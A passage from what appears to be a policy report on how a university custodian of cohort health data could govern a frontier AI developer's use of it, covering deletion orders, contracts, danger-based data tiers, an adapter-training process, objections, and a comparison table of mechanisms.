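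American enforcement also seems to be retreating. The OkCupid settlement only bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices. Clarifai deleted its models under pressure from members of Congress, without an order. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes an FTC commissioner who described deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". The FTC has also set aside a 2024 order against the generative AI company Rytr, which *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (Hogan Lovells) interprets as a sign of a wider shift. Even so, in June 2026 the FTC ordered an education company to delete unnecessary records after a breach affecting 10.1 million students (Mealey's, *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach*, 2026).

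European regulators may be more willing to order deletion. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* notes that EDPB guidance lists deletion among the measures for correcting an unlawfully developed model. On either continent, a regulator would struggle to find every model derived from the deleted one. A company can use one model to produce training data for the next, then delete the first and truthfully certify that it did so.

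The university could write deletion into its contract instead of relying on a regulator. An English court might not enforce a clause requiring the developer to destroy a frontier model, because it will not enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the interest the clause protects. It would be much more likely to enforce a clause requiring the developer to delete an adapter, and the developer could comply without losing its main product.

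### Restricting data by danger

Biosecurity researchers have proposed restricting data for a different reason, which is that some of it could help AI models gain dangerous abilities, such as predicting which variants of a virus would spread more easily. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting datasets by this risk into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4 and modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level adds controls to those below it, and most biological data would stay open. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the approach, which would treat the most dangerous data much like sensitive health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

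*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, applies a similar idea to models. It sorts tools by risk and sets out how to decide whether a user is legitimate and verify that status. Managed access also gives the provider a basis for overseeing how people use the tool, which a biobank lacks after it sends out a file.

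These levels do not depend on consent. Measurements of a virus grown in a dish could be at the top although they describe no person, while a volunteer's account of her depression would be at the bottom. The levels would not protect the cohort, but the method is worth copying. The university could rank its data by the harm that a model trained on them might do to other people. Voice recordings linked to psychiatric diagnoses would rank high because an employer could misuse the resulting model. Average blood pressure by age would rank low, and the university could publish it.

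Data that are already public are a problem for this system too. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without viruses that infect animals and plants, and it was poor at predicting them. Other researchers later gave it some of that ability by training the open model further on viral sequences that anyone can download.

### The developer's request, step by step

The frontier developer wants to use the cohort's records to improve its general-purpose model. With all the controls in place, the university could handle the data like this.

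1. The access committee refuses to let the records into the developer's main training data. It offers to consider an adapter that answers medical questions.
2. The university asks all 100,000 participants, and treats silence as a refusal. Suppose 40,000 agree.
3. Staff rank the data by danger. They keep back the voice recordings and psychiatric diagnoses, and remove the names of relatives and towns from the transcripts.
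4. Staff choose 4,000 of the 40,000 at random and keep their records out of training, so that a later test for leakage has a fair comparison group.
5. The developer signs a contract with the university and a trustee. It names the approved use, bars secrecy about the deal, and requires provenance records, outside audits and consent to any change of owner. The developer must delete the adapter if it breaks the terms.
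6. The developer brings a smaller model into the university's secure environment and trains the adapter there on the remaining 36,000 records.

After training, the controls move to the model.

7. Staff test the adapter for leakage, using the 4,000 people they set aside.
8. The university keeps the adapter and the smaller model on its own servers. The developer's chatbot sends medical questions there and receives answers.
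9. The committee publishes the approved use and reviews any new one. If the developer asks a year later to sell the service to insurers, the committee can refuse.
10. Permission expires after three years unless the committee renews it. The university can switch the service off sooner if an audit finds a breach.

Hosting the adapter would be expensive for the university, which would have to run a reliable service, take on privacy duties for the medical questions it receives from chatbot users, and limit queries to guard against distillation. Sending the adapter to the developer would be cheaper, but the university could no longer switch it off.

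The developer would get much less than it wanted and might withdraw. Participants would then lose any benefit the better medical answers might have brought. The university should accept that risk, because a control cannot bind the developer if the university will drop it to keep the developer interested.

### If an old copy is already public

Suppose that in 2015 a doctoral student posted 20,000 of the cohort's transcripts online with her analysis code, and the developer later collected them in a web crawl. The process fails at the first step, because the committee can refuse only a developer that applies. The participants' answers, the secure environment and the contract have no effect on the posted transcripts.

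The leakage test in step 7 would also become unreliable. Some of the 4,000 people set aside for comparison might be in the public copy, so the developer's smaller model could have learned about them before the model reached the university. They would then look more like members of the training set, and the test would understate what the adapter had leaked.

The university could still have the public copy taken down and announce clearly that nobody may train on it. Microsoft made no such announcement when it withdrew MS-Celeb-1M. If the developer wanted newer data, the contract could forbid it to use the old copy. A regulator might order deletion if the transcripts identified people and somebody could show that the developer had used them.

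After this loss, the university would still control everything it had collected since 2015, the linked health records, and its interviews with the other 80,000 participants. Cohort studies that are still collecting data keep their bargaining power longer than those that have finished.

### Objections

Some researchers will say that controls like these slow science. Their best example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and vaccine developers began work within days. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia researcher who finds the proposals for biological data and tools compelling, examines how the new data levels would have worked in those weeks. UK Biobank's closure after the listings is a more recent case.

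Access controls can hinder data sharing, which is a good reason to keep the strictest ones for requests to train general-purpose models. Ordinary research could go through a quick check, like the dbGaP committee that approved requests in a median of eight days. Custodians can also agree on emergency rules in advance. A lack of common rules can hinder sharing too. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues that American biological data sit in separate stores that do not work together, and proposes managed access to make them more useful.

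Another objection is that controls favour rich firms, and it is largely right about cost. A frontier developer can pay for lawyers, auditors and secure computing, but a three-person start-up or a university in a poor country often cannot. Strict rules could therefore leave only the largest companies able to use the best health data, even though the rules are meant to restrain them. Custodians could reduce the problem by scaling fees to income and hosting models that small teams can query. Open release would not remove the advantage, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model on the released data.

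The hardest objection concerns de-identified data. If nobody can recognise the participants, none of them loses privacy, and in many places the law no longer applies. Their interviews might make up one part in 11,000 of the model's training data. Excluding them could make the model slightly worse at helping sick people, in order to protect volunteers from a harm they would never notice.

This argument is sound for much of the cohort's data, and the university should share low-risk data freely. It fails where a model trained on the data could harm other people, as the depression detector could, or where volunteers would have refused to support the purpose. In the detector example, the participants' perfect anonymity did not protect the callers whom the insurer turned away.

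### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Evidence | Fit with frontier developers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training as a separate consent choice | Bridge2AI built consent and governance in early; surveys show that many people want a say | Good for new cohorts and for rare, large requests | Nobody can withdraw from a trained model |
| Committee review of later model uses | UK Biobank stopped approving insurers; purpose limitation for models is still a proposal | Good for an adapter or a model with one purpose | A general-purpose model has no single purpose to enforce |
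| Training in the custodian's environment | NHS England was able to pause Foresight | Good for small models and adapters | Developers will not bring their best models, and universities lack the computing power |
| Contract, provenance records and audit | UK Biobank traced listings to projects; OkCupid set no contractual limits | Essential if data leave the custodian | Relies on records that the developer keeps |
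| Fees, returned results or free access | Routine at UK Biobank | Easy to agree and monitor | Does not limit use, and may make the custodian dependent |
| Independent trustee | Little; most health-data trusts only advise | Useful when owners change or the custodian has a conflict of interest | Untested with AI companies |
| Deletion of the model | FTC orders since 2019, mostly against makers of specialised tools | Good for adapters, poor for whole frontier models | Often disproportionate, hard to verify, and losing favour at the FTC |
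| Tiers based on danger | Proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues | Helps custodians decide which data need strict controls | Ignores consent and cannot recall public data |
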